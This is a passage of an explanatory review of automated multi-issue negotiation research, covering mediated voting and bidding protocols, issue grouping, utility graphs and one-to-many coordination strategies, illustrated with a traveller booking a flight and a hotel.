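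Two switching agents got 550 each, and if one of them had climbed from the start instead, it would have got 500. Two climbers got 400 each, and if one of them had switched instead, it would have got 340. In both cases, neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

### Letting the mediator take the risk

The remedy was to move the annealing to the mediator. The agents can vote as hill-climbers, and the mediator sometimes continues from a contract that one or both of them rejected. It does this less often as the talks go on.

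Plain yes-or-no votes gave poor results, so Klein and colleagues had the agents mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counts as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator adopts any change whose votes total at least 0, so one agent's strong accept overrides the other's weak reject. Agents voting this way reached about 99% of the best joint score.

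It also rewarded agents for marking every vote as strong. Limiting the number of strong votes didn't help, because an agent could save them for the end. What worked was a limit on overrides. At no point in the talks can either agent be more than three overrides ahead of the other. The table gives each agent's score, with the joint score in the last column of each pair:

| Votes | No limit: agents | No limit: joint | With limit: agents | With limit: joint |
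|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 84%, 84% | 99% | 84%, 84% | 98% |
| One exaggerates | 93% (exaggerator), 66% | 93% | 78% (exaggerator), 81% | 92% |
| Both exaggerate | 81%, 81% | 92% | 79%, 79% | 91% |

When overrides are limited, an agent does better by being honest, whatever the other agent does. An agent that exaggerates wastes its overrides on changes that bring it little. This result held for agents that exaggerated all the time, at random or only near the end, but Klein and colleagues have not proved that it holds for every kind of lie.

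The mediated runs took 2,500 proposals each, partly because the mediator picks changes blindly. Both agents also have to trust a program that is allowed to ignore their votes. The version without a mediator avoids both problems. The agents take turns proposing a change to one issue, the other votes, and a dice roll that both can see determines whether a rejected change goes through anyway. Each agent starts with two tokens and must hand one over whenever it overrides the other. This version also averaged 99%, in about 200 exchanges.

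The improvement is smaller when measured against ordinary concession, which reached 94%, than against two hill-climbers, which reached 86%. These preferences were also fairly easy to search. An agent working alone got about 97% of its best score just by repeatedly making the single change that helped most. Klein and colleagues expected interactions among three or more issues to be harder and left them to future work.

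### Bidding with regions of contracts

Ito, Hattori and Klein (2007), in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, replaced votes with bids. Later versions of their protocol use weighted constraints like those of Scafeş and Bădică, where a contract scores the total weight of the constraints it meets. The protocol can handle more than two agents, and has four steps:

1. *Sampling.* Each agent picks random contracts and works out its own score for each. In one set of tests, it took 200 samples per issue.
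2. *Adjustment.* From each sample, the agent runs a short annealing search for a better contract nearby. The search has to be short, because long searches would all tend to end on the same highest peak.
3. *Bidding.* If the adjusted contract scores above a threshold, the agent bids the whole region of contracts that meet the same constraints, and states what the region is worth to it.
4. *Choice.* The mediator looks for combinations of bids, one from each agent, that have at least one contract in common. It picks the combination with the highest total value.

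A regional bid reveals less than a full utility function, and it covers a range of contracts that other agents' bids can overlap. But the number of bid combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. If the mediator can check 6.4 million combinations, four agents can send 50 bids each, while ten agents can send only four each.

Adding issues causes a separate problem, because bids have to overlap on every issue. If two bids have an 80% chance of overlapping on any one issue, they overlap on all of them 33% of the time with five issues and about 1% of the time with 20.

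Fujita, Ito and Klein (2008) had representatives negotiate over several rounds in *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations*. Their protocol made it easier to add agents, but adding issues remained difficult. In 2009, Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues found that sampling-based bidding performed drastically worse when utilities had many narrow peaks. In that case, an agent looking for its highest score sends bids that each cover few contracts, so they rarely overlap with other agents' bids.

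### Trading value for a better chance of a deal

Their answer was to have agents prefer larger bids. *Addressing stability issues in mediated complex contract negotiations* (Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues, 2010) describes the method and tests what happens when agents are selfish. An agent ranks a possible bid by its *quality factor*,

Q = u^α × v^(1−α)

where u is the bid's utility, v is the number of contracts in it, and α says how much the agent cares about utility. With α = 0.5, a bid worth 100 points that contains 4 contracts has a quality of 20, and one worth 64 points that contains 25 contracts has a quality of 40. An agent with α = 1 looks only at utility and prefers the 100-point bid.

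They ran six agents negotiating over six issues and varied how rugged the utilities were. Their measure is the *correlation length*, roughly how far one can move from a contract before its score stops being a good guide to the scores around it. The baseline was the product of the agents' utilities in the best contract an optimiser could find with full information. These are the median results for the better of their two bidding methods:

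| Correlation length | Best α | Result at that α | Result if all agents use α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (most rugged) | 0.6 | 55% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 84% | 0% |
| 4.3 | 0.8 | 98% | 0% |
| 5.9 (smoothest) | Several | 100% | 100% |

A result of 0% means the talks failed. At a correlation length of 4.0, a single agent that switched to α = 1 while the others cooperated roughly doubled its own score, but the talks failed if a second agent also switched. In the most rugged cases, one selfish agent was enough to prevent a deal, so it gained nothing by being selfish.

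To discourage selfish bidding, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues had the mediator give more influence to agents whose bids scored higher on its own measure, which could be size alone. This removed most of the gain from selfishness, but in some cases it also made the deals worse. At 4.0, the median fell from 95% to 81% when the mediator looked only at size. The rule can also penalize an honest agent. For example, a traveller who must attend a conference on fixed dates has to send narrow bids, which the mediator can't distinguish from selfish ones.

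Agents could also lie about what their bids were worth. An agent that multiplied the stated value of its favourite bids by 10,000 raised its real score by up to about 50%. The gain practically disappeared when the mediator rescaled every agent's stated values to the same fixed range.

The tests use only six issues. If each has ten values, as in the examples Lopez-Carmona and colleagues give, there are a million contracts, few enough for each agent to list its score for every one. The tests are therefore better evidence about incentives than about very large contracts. They do cite earlier runs with up to 14 agents and 20 issues in which optimality stayed high and failures were rare, but every agent in those runs used α = 0.5.

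### Cutting the weaker links

Another way to deal with many issues is to split the contract into parts. In *An Approach to Scalable Multi-issue Negotiation*, Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010) have each agent report how strongly the issues in each pair depend on each other. They tried four measures of strength: the number of constraints that involve both issues, the number of issues in those constraints, their total value, and the product of the last two.

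The mediator adds up the reports and sorts the issues into groups, trying to keep strongly linked issues together. The agents prepare bids on the whole contract as before, then cut each bid into one piece per group. The mediator finds the best overlap within each group and joins the winning pieces into a contract.

Each piece keeps the full value of the original bid, which can mislead the mediator. Suppose the traveller bids 5 for the Tuesday trip and 8 for the Wednesday trip, and the mediator puts the flight and the room in different groups. The mediator then has a bid of 8 for a Wednesday flight and a bid of 5 for a Tuesday room. If the operator's bids rule out a Wednesday room, the mediator may combine the Wednesday flight with the Tuesday room, a trip worth 2 to the traveller.

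In the tests, issues had ten possible values, constraints covered one or more issues, and the mediator made three groups. Each setting had 100 negotiations, and the baseline was the best joint score an annealing search found. The original bidding protocol gave the best contracts in the two easiest cases but never reached a deal in the third. Grouping failed about as rarely as the quality-factor method and found better contracts when there were many issues. The optimality figures exclude failed negotiations, so they overstate the performance of any method that succeeds only in easy cases.

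With four agents, splitting the issues into more groups reduced failures but lowered the quality of the deals, because more linked issues ended up in different groups. In *An Automated Consensus Mechanism Based on Adjustment of Issue-groups for Multi-issue Negotiation* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2011), the mediator adjusts the number of groups over several rounds, which led to better agreements. *Scalable Negotiation Protocol based on Issue-Grouping for Highly Nonlinear Situation* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2010) also groups issues by how they depend on each other, then uses the agents' votes to find a partial contract for each group.

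Agents can also replace their utility function with an approximation that scores each issue separately. Tykhonov (2010) does this in *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies* so that agents can use existing strategies, most of which can't handle dependent issues.

In the traveller's table, the separate scores that fit best when all four trips have equal weight rate a Wednesday flight with a Tuesday room at 4.5, although it is worth 2, and the matching Tuesday trip at 2.5, although it is worth 5. Tykhonov's method therefore gives more weight to contracts near the expected outcome. If the agent expects the Wednesday trip and ignores the Tuesday one, separate scores can fit the other three trips exactly, but they rate the Tuesday trip at −5.

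Lopez-Carmona and colleagues review an earlier version of this method by Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov. It came close to the original outcome when utilities were smooth, but its errors could grow as the dependences became more complex. It also needs an estimate of the final deal before negotiation begins.

### Utility graphs

Grouping loses quality because it ignores the links between groups. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations*, split the contract without ignoring any links. In a *utility graph*, each yes-or-no issue is a point with a weight, and a line between two points shows the value, positive or negative, that having both adds. A *hypergraph* also allows links among three or more issues.

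In one example, a buyer and a seller negotiate over four items. Item 1 is worth 7 to the buyer and item 2 is worth 5, but having both reduces their combined value by 5 because they overlap. Items 3 and 4 are each worth 4, but only if the buyer also gets item 2. (The printed formula repeats the term for item 3, evidently a misprint for item 4.) Each item costs the seller 2. The deal includes a payment, which lets the agents share any gain, so the best bundle is the one with the highest total value after costs, whatever the size of the payment.

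Buying item 1 alone gives a gain of 5, and adding or removing any single item lowers it. To find something better, the mediator can fix item 2 first, because it is the only item linked to the others. There are two cases:

- Without item 2, only item 1 is worth including, for a gain of 5.
- With item 2, which gains 3, items 3 and 4 add 2 each and item 1 adds nothing, for a gain of 7.

The best gain is therefore 7, with or without item 1. Item 2 forms the *cut-set*, the group of issues whose removal splits the graph into separate parts.

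For a larger contract, the mediator merges the agents' graphs and uses hMETIS, an existing program for dividing graphs, to find a small cut-set that leaves parts of similar size. For every way of setting the cut-set issues, it asks the agents about the possible contracts in each part and keeps the best one. It then adds up the parts and picks the setting with the highest total. If C is the number of cut-set issues and P₁, P₂, … are the sizes of the parts, the number of questions is roughly

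2^C × (2^P₁ + 2^P₂ + …)

When one cut-set issue separates the other 20 issues into two parts of ten, the search takes 4,096 questions, compared with 2,097,152 for checking all 21 issues together. Using more parts makes each one easier to search but enlarges the cut-set. For graphs with 1,000 issues, a division into around 40 parts of about 25 issues each needed the fewest questions.

How well this works depends on the pattern of links. Robu and Klein generated three kinds of graph, each with 50 issues and 50 links:

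| Kind of graph | Issues in the cut-set | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free: a few issues have most of the links | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Small-world: mostly links between neighbours | 4–5 | 142,336 |
| Random | 8–10 | 806,912 |

The baseline, a search through every contract, would take about 10¹⁵ questions. The graph method is also guaranteed to find the best contract, unlike the mediators of 2003. With this method, the mediator asks the agents for exact scores. If the agents only say which of two contracts they prefer, the mediator needs 4 to 5.5 times as many questions for graphs of 20 to 100 issues.

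Robu and Klein write that the method can handle thousands or even tens of thousands of issues if the graph is scale-free, but they ran complete negotiations only up to 200 issues. Their figures for 500 to 2,000 issues are estimates, and for 10,000 they only divided the graph.

The paper's own formula suggests that the larger sizes are out of reach. The reported cut-set is about 2.5% of the issues, and the parts have around 20 issues each. For 1,000 issues, that means 25 cut-set issues and roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ questions, which would take about 20 days at a billion questions per second. For 2,000 issues, it would take millions of years at the same rate. The method is still vastly faster than checking every contract, but only because checking every contract is so infeasible.

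A better algorithm could reduce the searching further, since a part linked to only two cut-set issues doesn't need a new search when a different cut-set issue changes. Robu and Klein mention that a recursive version would reduce the work.

The simulations also don't test whether agents answer honestly. An agent that overstates its scores could shift the result in its favor, as in the bidding protocols. There are too many questions for a person to answer, so a program would first need a model of what its user wants.

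### How realistic are random preferences?

How well the methods perform depends largely on how the researchers generate the preferences. In the 2003 experiments, every pair of the 100 clauses interacts. Such a graph has no small cut-set, so Robu and Klein's method would have to search nearly everything. Robu and Klein's own graphs have only about one link per issue. They argue that real preferences are unlikely to be dense and may often be scale-free, because that pattern appears in online commerce and many other networks. But a network of products that people buy together doesn't show what any one buyer would pay for a combination, and Robu and Klein don't measure any real buyer's preferences.

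The results of the constraint experiments also depend heavily on how wide the constraints are. When Lopez-Carmona and colleagues drew constraints 3 to 7 values wide, the correlation length was 5.9 and agents could reach the best result even if all of them were selfish. With constraints 1 or 2 values wide, the correlation length was 2.8 and the best median result was 55%. A company choosing a protocol would need to know which of these cases its own contracts resemble.

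A shared budget, such as the traveller's €900, fits none of these models well. In a utility graph, it would link all the priced items. Cutting the graph wouldn't separate them unless the mediator also tracked how much of the budget each part used.

The simulations also draw each agent's preferences independently. A buyer and a seller usually want opposite things on price but may agree on much else, such as avoiding a late delivery. If their interests were completely opposed, a mediator could not find a deal that was better for both. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues list the correlation between agents' preferences as a topic for future work.

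In some problems, researchers don't have to invent the links between items. *Multi-Agent Nonlinear Negotiation for Wi-Fi Channel Assignment*, by De la Hoz, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues, applies this kind of negotiation to choosing radio channels. The best channel for one access point depends on the channels its neighbours use, and the physical layout determines which of them interfere. For hotel or supply contracts, researchers would have to find the links by studying past deals or asking buyers to compare combinations.

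## Simulations of one agent coordinating linked deals with several partners

A mediator can improve a contract only if all the parties are bargaining over the same one. A traveller's airline and hotel have nothing to settle with each other, so the traveller's own agent must coordinate the two deals. Most simulations of this problem use a design from Rahwan, Kowalczyk and Pham (2002), in *Intelligent Agents for Automated One-to-Many e-Commerce Negotiation*. The buyer runs a separate negotiating thread for each seller. After every round, the threads report to a coordinator, which judges how well each is doing and sends back new instructions. Unlike an auction, this design lets the buyer make counter-offers and be tough with one seller while conceding to another.

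### Finding one good deal

The first coordinators looked for a single deal. Nguyen and Jennings, in *Coordinating multiple concurrent negotiations* (2004), tested their own design against three that they took from Rahwan and colleagues:

- The *desperate* coordinator takes the first acceptable deal and stops all the other threads.
- The *patient* coordinator waits until every thread has finished and takes the best deal.
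- The *optimised patient* coordinator also waits, but it tells the threads the value of the best deal so far, so that none of them accepts less.

Nguyen and Jennings' coordinator also chooses how each thread bargains. It keeps a record of how often each strategy has led to a deal with each type of seller, and how good those deals were. In their example, the record looks like this:

| Buyer's strategy | Against a seller who concedes readily | Against a stubborn seller |
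|---|---|---|
| Concede early | 35% chance of a deal worth 0.5 | 75% chance of a deal worth 0.4 |
| Concede steadily | 25% chance of a deal worth 0.35 | 28% chance of a deal worth 0.4 |
| Hold out until the deadline is near | 60% chance of a deal worth 0.7 | 15% chance of a deal worth 0.65 |

If 45 of 100 sellers concede readily, conceding early yields 0.45 × 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.2438 on average. Holding out yields 0.2426, so the coordinator concedes early in the first thread. For the second thread, it assumes that 45 of the remaining 99 sellers concede readily. Holding out is now slightly better, at 0.2441 against 0.2432.

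That update is a mistake because it treats the first seller as stubborn when the coordinator has only picked a strategy for that seller and has learned nothing about it. The update's only useful effect is to give different threads different strategies.

The rule also scores each thread on its own, although the buyer will keep only the best deal. Suppose ten sellers act independently. If the buyer holds out against all of them, it has about a 99% chance of at least one deal, worth around 0.65 or 0.7. If it concedes early to all of them, it is almost sure of a deal, but the deal is worth only 0.4 or 0.5.

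The coordinator benefits mainly from reclassifying sellers during the talks as their concessions change, and switching strategy if necessary. Nguyen and Jennings simulated up to 30 sellers, one to eight issues and deadlines of 5 to 30 rounds, with 2,000 runs per experiment. Their coordinator's final deals were 6–8% better than those of the optimised patient coordinator, and 11–21% below the best possible with full information. Of the threads that switched strategy, 30–40% reached a deal they would otherwise have missed, and 12% lost one. With fewer than about ten rounds, the coordinator saw too few offers to classify the sellers well. The simulated sellers based their concessions on elapsed time or copied the buyer's, so their behaviour was unusually easy to classify.

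Williams, Robu and colleagues, in *Negotiating Concurrently with Unknown Opponents in Complex, Real-Time Domains* (2012), used tougher opponents. They took seven finalists from a 2011 competition between negotiating programs, all written by other people. Their coordinator doesn't need to know in advance what types of seller exist. Each thread uses the offers it has received to estimate how likely its seller is to accept a given offer at each later moment. The coordinator picks the most promising moment and then a target utility u for the buyer. In the simpler version, all the threads share one target, and the coordinator maximises

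u × (1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ))

where P₁ is the chance that the first seller accepts an offer worth u to the buyer, and so on. Suppose each seller would accept an offer worth 0.6 to the buyer with a chance of 60%, one worth 0.7 with a chance of 40%, and one worth 0.8 with a chance of 25%. With one seller or three, the best target is 0.6. With seven it is 0.8, because there is now an 87% chance that at least one of them accepts.

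Williams and colleagues imitated competition from other buyers by making sellers leave at random, so that on average one remained at the deadline. Their strategy scored 13–26% higher than an adapted version of Nguyen and Jennings' strategy, and the gap widened with the number of sellers. Giving each thread its own target worked no better than giving all threads a shared one, partly because the extra computing left time for fewer offers.

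The tests first covered all the scenarios from the 2011 competition. Most were dropped because even very simple strategies got good deals as soon as one seller conceded easily. The remaining tests used the three largest scenarios from two years of the competition, with the buyer's and sellers' preferences made strictly opposed. The gains from clever coordination were therefore found in difficult markets, and a buyer may not need it when one of many sellers concedes easily.

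### Which linked negotiation goes first

When the buyer needs several deals, the coordinator has to decide whether to negotiate them together or in turn. Niu, Ren and Zhang (2018), in *Feasible negotiation procedures for multiple interdependent negotiations*, link the issues with linear constraints of the form

μ₁s₁ + μ₂s₂ + … ≤ Q

where each s is the value on offer for one issue, each μ is a fixed coefficient, and Q is a limit. If the traveller needs a room for three nights, the constraint is fare + 3 × nightly rate ≤ 900. Niu and colleagues compare three procedures:

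- In the *successive* procedure, the agent finishes one negotiation before starting the next, beginning with the most important. If the fare comes to €600, the agent can then pay at most €100 a night.
- In the *concurrent* procedure, all the negotiations run at once, and each new offer has to respect the constraint given the latest offers elsewhere. If the agent's latest fare offer is €480, it can offer up to €140 a night. If it raises the fare offer to €540, the limit for the room drops to €120.
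- In the *clustered* procedure, the agent groups negotiations that share many constraints. It runs the negotiations within a group concurrently and the groups one after another.

The first simulations covered 4, 8, 16 and 30 negotiations, with half as many constraints as negotiations. Later ones kept 20 negotiations and varied the number of constraints from none to 20. Each negotiation had three to eight issues and a deadline of 10 to 20 rounds, each constraint tied two to five issues together, and both sides conceded by a formula based on time. Each setting ran 100 times.

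The concurrent procedure gave the highest utility and success rate but took the most rounds. The successive procedure was lowest on all three measures, and the clustered procedure fell in between. As the number of constraints rose, utility and success rate fell and negotiations took more rounds.

Niu and colleagues don't explain why concurrency helps. It probably helps because the agent can still adjust its offers in one deal as another develops. If the hotel won't go below €110 a night, an agent that negotiates the deals in succession may already have agreed to a €600 fare, which leaves only €100 a night. In concurrent talks, the agent would have kept its fare offers down to €570 as it raised its offers for the room, leaving enough for the hotel.

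The ranking by speed counts the rounds of all the negotiations together, so it apparently measures how much work the agent does, not how long the user waits. Ten negotiations of 15 rounds each total 150 rounds whether they run one after another or concurrently, but the concurrent ones could all finish after 15.

Two other features of the experiment limit what it shows about linked items. Niu and colleagues add up the utilities of the successful negotiations, so a flight without a room counts as a partial success even though it is worth nothing to the traveller. They also report the same ranking for every number of constraints they tested, including zero. Without constraints, the order of the talks shouldn't affect the deals, so any difference there must come from chance or from a detail of the simulation they don't describe.

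### Making offers without taking turns

When a coordinator works in rounds, the slowest seller sets the pace. An, Sim and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous-Time Negotiation Mechanism for Software Agents*, let the buyer move on before everyone has replied. After the first reply arrives, the buyer waits for a time that depends on how much the sellers' reaction times vary:

waiting time = (slowest − fastest) × (1 − S / Smax)

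S is the standard deviation of the reaction times divided by their mean, and Smax is the slowest time divided by the mean. If three hotels take 2, 4 and 12 seconds, S is 0.72 and Smax is 2, so the buyer waits 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 seconds after the first reply. By then two of the three hotels have replied, and the buyer makes its next offers to those two. In simulations of bargaining over price alone, An and colleagues found that this gave better outcomes than waiting for every seller to reply, but the buyer needs a good idea of how fast each seller is.

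Baarslag, Elfrink and colleagues (2021), in *Bargaining Chips*, got rid of turns altogether. The chips in their framework stand for any indivisible goods, and the sellers offer them in bundles at various prices. Each thread follows the *Asynchronous Offers Protocol*, which has four messages: an offer, an acceptance, an acknowledgement and an end. These rules decide whether a sequence of messages is valid:

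1. Either side can make an offer at any time while the thread is open, even several in a row. Each offer replaces whatever the sender said before, including an acceptance.
2. An agent can accept only the other side's latest offer.
3. An agent can acknowledge only if the other side's latest message is an acceptance. The acknowledgement makes the deal binding and closes the thread.
4. Either side can end an open thread without a deal. A thread also fails if it is still open at the deadline.

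Suppose the traveller's agent accepts a hotel's offer of €420 and then learns that the fare has gone up to €520. Until the hotel acknowledges the acceptance, the agent can cancel it by sending a new offer of €380.

This *double acceptance*, which requires an acknowledgement after an acceptance, works like a confirm message. If two hotels accept the agent's offers, it can acknowledge one and end the thread with the other, so the protocol has no decommitment message and neither side has to calculate a penalty. But once the agent acknowledges a flight, it can't switch to a cheaper one it finds later.

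Results from Williams and colleagues suggest how much an agent loses when it can't withdraw from a deal. Their protocol had a confirming message and also allowed decommitment for a penalty of 0.1. When they made the penalty infinite, which rules out withdrawing, scores fell by at most 0.04. But their buyer needed only one contract, so it still had a usable deal if it couldn't withdraw. A traveller who can't return the flight after the hotel talks fail is worse off. To reduce this risk, the agent can wait until both the airline and the hotel have accepted and then acknowledge both at once. The hotel could still replace its acceptance with a new offer just before the acknowledgement arrives.

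The definition treats a thread as a single ordered list of messages. On a real network, the hotel's acknowledgement and the agent's new offer of €380 could be in transit at the same time, and the two sides would then disagree about whether they have a deal. Two programs using this protocol would need a shared server or some other way to agree on which message came first.

### Three decisions for a coordinator

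Under this protocol, an accepted offer that nobody has acknowledged yet is *pending*. Baarslag and colleagues describe a coordinator by how it handles pending deals:

- *When to decide.* A desperate coordinator approves or rejects each deal as soon as it is pending. A patient one waits until every thread is either pending or finished.
- *How to select.* A greedy coordinator goes through the deals one at a time and takes each one that improves the total so far. A look-ahead coordinator compares all the combinations of pending deals and takes the best.
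- *Whether to update the other threads.* An open-loop coordinator leaves them alone. A closed-loop one changes their goals after each deal, so that they bargain for what is still missing.

In their worked case, a buyer wants ten chips of one colour, whatever the price, and deals for 6, 8, 5 and 5 chips become pending in that order. The results depend on the coordinator:

| Coordinator | What it does | Chips |
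|---|---|---|
| Desperate, greedy, open-loop | Takes 6. Rejects 8, which would make 14. Takes 5, which makes 11. Rejects the last 5. | 11 |
| Patient, greedy, open-loop | Takes 8, the closest single deal. Any other deal would then overshoot by more than 2. | 8 |
| Patient, look-ahead, open-loop | Compares all the combinations and takes 5 + 5. | 10 |
| Desperate, greedy, closed-loop | Takes 6 and tells the other threads to aim for 4. Gets an offer of 3 and takes it. Rejects the next offer, of 4. | 9 |

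The closed-loop coordinator receives different offers than the other coordinators do because its threads request different quantities after the first deal. If sellers only sell in bulk, its threads can't get the small bundles they request, and its advantage shrinks.

Not every combination of the three choices makes sense. A desperate coordinator can't look ahead, because it only ever has one deal to consider. A fully patient one gains nothing by updating its threads, because they have all stopped bargaining by the time it makes a decision. Baarslag and colleagues mention coordinators in between, such as one that waits only until all the sellers of a particular item have a deal pending, but didn't test any.

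Greedy selection also doesn't suit items that are useful only together. Six chips out of ten are worth something, so a first deal can improve the total. But for the traveller, a flight without a room scores 0, which is worse than staying at home. A greedy coordinator would reject the flight, and then reject the room because there was no flight. A patient look-ahead coordinator would take both. A greedy coordinator could buy the trip only if the user's score for a flight alone included the chance of finding a room later.

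### Offers that last and offers that expire

Baarslag and colleagues compared these four coordinators in over 20,000 simulations, along with the desperate and patient coordinators of Rahwan and colleagues, which make only one deal. The buyer wanted ten types of chip, 10 to 15 of each, and faced ten sellers. Together, the sellers had 1.5 to 5 times as many chips as the buyer needed. The researchers scored each result against an estimate of the best a central planner could have done.

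In the first experiment, pending deals stayed available until the deadline. Among the open-loop coordinators, the patient ones did best. Looking ahead beat greedy selection when at least 20% of the sellers offered each chip. With fewer sellers, there were hardly any combinations to choose from. The multi-deal coordinators made an average of 5.8 deals and scored far higher than the single-deal ones, which was inevitable because a single seller could rarely supply ten types of chip.

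The desperate closed-loop coordinator did about as well as the patient look-ahead one, with no significant difference when 40–80% of the sellers offered each chip and only a small difference above 80%. Updating the other threads on what was still missing therefore made up for most of what the buyer lost by deciding early.

In the second experiment, a pending deal could become unavailable near the end of the talks, with a probability ranging from 0 to 50%. The desperate closed-loop coordinator now had a clear advantage over the patient look-ahead one. The patient open-loop coordinators still beat the desperate open-loop one when the chance of expiry was 20% or less, but the desperate one did better when it was between 35% and 50%.

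A buyer looking for only one deal always did better by being patient, whatever the chance of expiry. It had 7.5 deals on average to choose from, so losing a few mattered little. When a buyer needs many deals, each one that expires leaves it short. An expired deal would be even worse for the traveller, who needs every item, than for the buyer of chips.

Baarslag and colleagues conclude that deciding early and updating the other threads outperforms the other combinations, especially when offers can expire. Their second experiment supports this, but in most of the first one the patient look-ahead coordinator was just as good. They also warn that the closed-loop results depend on how the individual threads bargain. The threads in these tests accepted any bundle with a positive score, and the sellers offered random bundles from a prepared list of 100. The experiments therefore show how to choose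 from a stream of offers but provide much less evidence about the protocol, since no seller ever responded to a counter-offer or a retracted acceptance.

### Ordinary agents under a coordinator

A closed-loop coordinator needs threads that can change their goals during a negotiation, which most existing two-party programs can't do. In *Autonomous Bidding & Coordinated Acceptance in One-to-Many Negotiations*, Koça, Baarslag and Jonker let such programs bid as usual while a coordinator passes their messages to and from the sellers. The programs have no information about the other threads, and only the coordinator can accept or confirm a deal. When a deal comes up, the coordinator estimates how the other threads will end and compares the best total it could reach with the deal and without it. It accepts if the total with the deal is higher and otherwise ends the negotiation with that seller.

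Suppose the coordinator expects the four sellers from the earlier case to end up at 6, 8, 5 and 5 chips. It turns down the deal for 6 because the best total with it is 11 and the best without it is 10. It turns down the 8 for the same reason. If its expectations are correct, it then takes both fives and gets exactly ten chips without making any seller wait. But if the last two sellers offer only 2 chips each, it ends up with 4 because it has already turned down the 6 and the 8.

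Koça and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with ten sellers and ten types of item. To measure how much utility is lost when the bidding is uncoordinated, they gave the coordinator perfect forecasts and assumed that each program always got the best deal its seller would accept. The team of programs reached a utility of 0.68, which is 87% of the 0.78 reached by a central planner that knew everything, though real programs would do worse. In a second experiment, in which the programs got poorer deals, a team with perfect forecasts always beat one that decided without forecasts. Koça and colleagues left imperfect forecasts to future work, so the simulations don't show how accurate a forecast must be to be worth using.

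### How many sellers to approach, and at what price

In the designs so far, the number of threads is given. A program can now open a new thread very cheaply, so an agent might be tempted to contact every seller it can find. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, work out when that is a mistake. In their model, a shop has already taken a customer's order and needs to buy one unit of the product from one of several sellers. It has time for only one round of parallel talks. Before they begin, it chooses the number of threads m and a single price cap b, the most that any thread may pay. The other quantities are:

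- V, the value of filling the order, before paying the seller
- L, the loss if no seller agrees
- κ, the cost of each thread
- δ, the cost of each acceptance beyond the first, such as the work of cancelling it
- q, the chance that any one seller accepts the cap

The chance that at least one seller accepts is S = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, and the expected profit is

(V + L + δ − b) × S − L − κm − δmq

The shop receives mq acceptances on average and keeps S of them, so the formula includes a charge of δ for each of the mq acceptances and a refund of δ for each of the S it keeps.

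With V = €20, L = €10, δ = €2, κ = €0.50, q = 0.5 and b = €10, the expected profit is 22 × S − 10 − 1.5 × m. One thread loses €0.50 on average, two make €3.50, three make €4.75 and four make €4.625, so three is best. A fourth thread raises the chance of filling the order from 87.5% to 93.75%, which is worth 22 × 0.0625 = €1.375, but it costs €0.50 to run and adds €1 in expected cancellation costs.

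Cancelling the order straight away would cost €10, so running even one thread is better. Each extra thread at the same cap adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. The agent should therefore stop adding threads when the next one would cost more than it brings in.

The shop can also change the cap. Suppose the sellers' lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between €5 and €15, so that a cap of €10 gives q = 0.5, as before. The best cap then falls as the number of threads rises:

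| Threads | Profit at a cap of €10 | Best cap | Profit at the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −€0.50 | €15.00 | €4.50 |
| 2 | €3.50 | €11.80 | €4.41 |
| 3 | €4.75 | €10.20 | €4.77 |
| 4 | €4.63 | €9.30 | €4.86 |
| 5 | €3.81 | €8.70 | €4.79 |

With one seller, the shop should offer €15, which guarantees the order. With four, it can offer €9.30 and still fill the order about 89% of the time. Four threads are best when the shop can also choose the cap, although three were best with the cap fixed at €10. Xu and Zhu prove that the best cap never rises when threads are added, provided that each further increase in the chance of acceptance costs at least as much as the last and the best choice isn't at an extreme. In this example, the best plan earns only €0.36 more than paying one seller €15.

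A wider spread in the prices sellers will accept can help or hurt the buyer. Suppose half the hotels in a town would accept €300 and the other half want €500. A buyer who can approach ten hotels should offer €300, because at least one will almost certainly accept. A buyer who can approach only one and badly needs a room has to offer €500. If every hotel charged €400, the first buyer would be worse off and the second better off. For price distributions that are symmetrical around a fixed average, Xu and Zhu show that more spread helps when each seller has less than a 50% chance of accepting under the buyer's best plan, and hurts when the chance is above 50%.

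The planner was tested on 1,944 simulated markets, which covered every combination of six market sizes, from 1 to 50 sellers, and several values for the spread of prices and the other costs. Each method's gain was how much more it earned than cancelling the order. Approaching a single seller with the best cap achieved 61.4% of the planner's gain, always offering the average price achieved 72.7%, and contacting every seller achieved 85.7%. Choosing a cap that each seller had an 80% chance of accepting achieved 44.0%. The planner was bound to earn the most because each rival method is a restricted version of it, so the useful result is how much each restriction reduces the gain. The planner used about seven threads on average, and about 17 when 50 sellers were available.

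To use the planner, a shop has to know how likely sellers are to accept each price. Xu and Zhu had the planner learn this from samples of the sellers' lowest acceptable prices. Its average loss was about 7% of the average price with 25 samples and 0.3% with 1,000. Real records would be less informative, since they show only which offers sellers accepted or refused.

Wrong assumptions about how sellers resemble one another reduce profit much more. The model draws each seller's lowest price independently from the same distribution, but in practice a shortage might raise all their prices at once. In one market with 20 sellers, the plan was to contact 14, with an expected profit of 0.519. When Xu and Zhu made the sellers' prices strongly correlated, the same plan earned 0.042. A planner that accounted for the correlation contacted only four sellers, offered them more and earned 0.169.

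The advantage of parallel talks also depends on having time for only one round. Suppose the shop, with the numbers above and a cap of €10, could approach up to three sellers one at a time and stop at the first acceptance. It would never have to cancel a deal and would open 1.75 threads on average, so its expected profit would be 10 × 0.875 − 10 × 0.125 − 0.5 × 1.75 = €6.63, compared with €4.75 for approaching all three at once. Xu and Zhu point out that if retries were immediate and nearly free, negotiating with sellers one at a time would never be worse.

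The model covers bargaining over the price of one unit of one product, so it can't plan a flight and a room together. A traveller's agent could still use it for the second purchase. If the agent has already bought a non-refundable flight for €480, it can include the €480 in L, the loss from failing to find a room. A larger L leads the planner to use more threads or a higher cap, which makes a deal more likely. The planner wouldn't show whether buying the flight first was a good idea.

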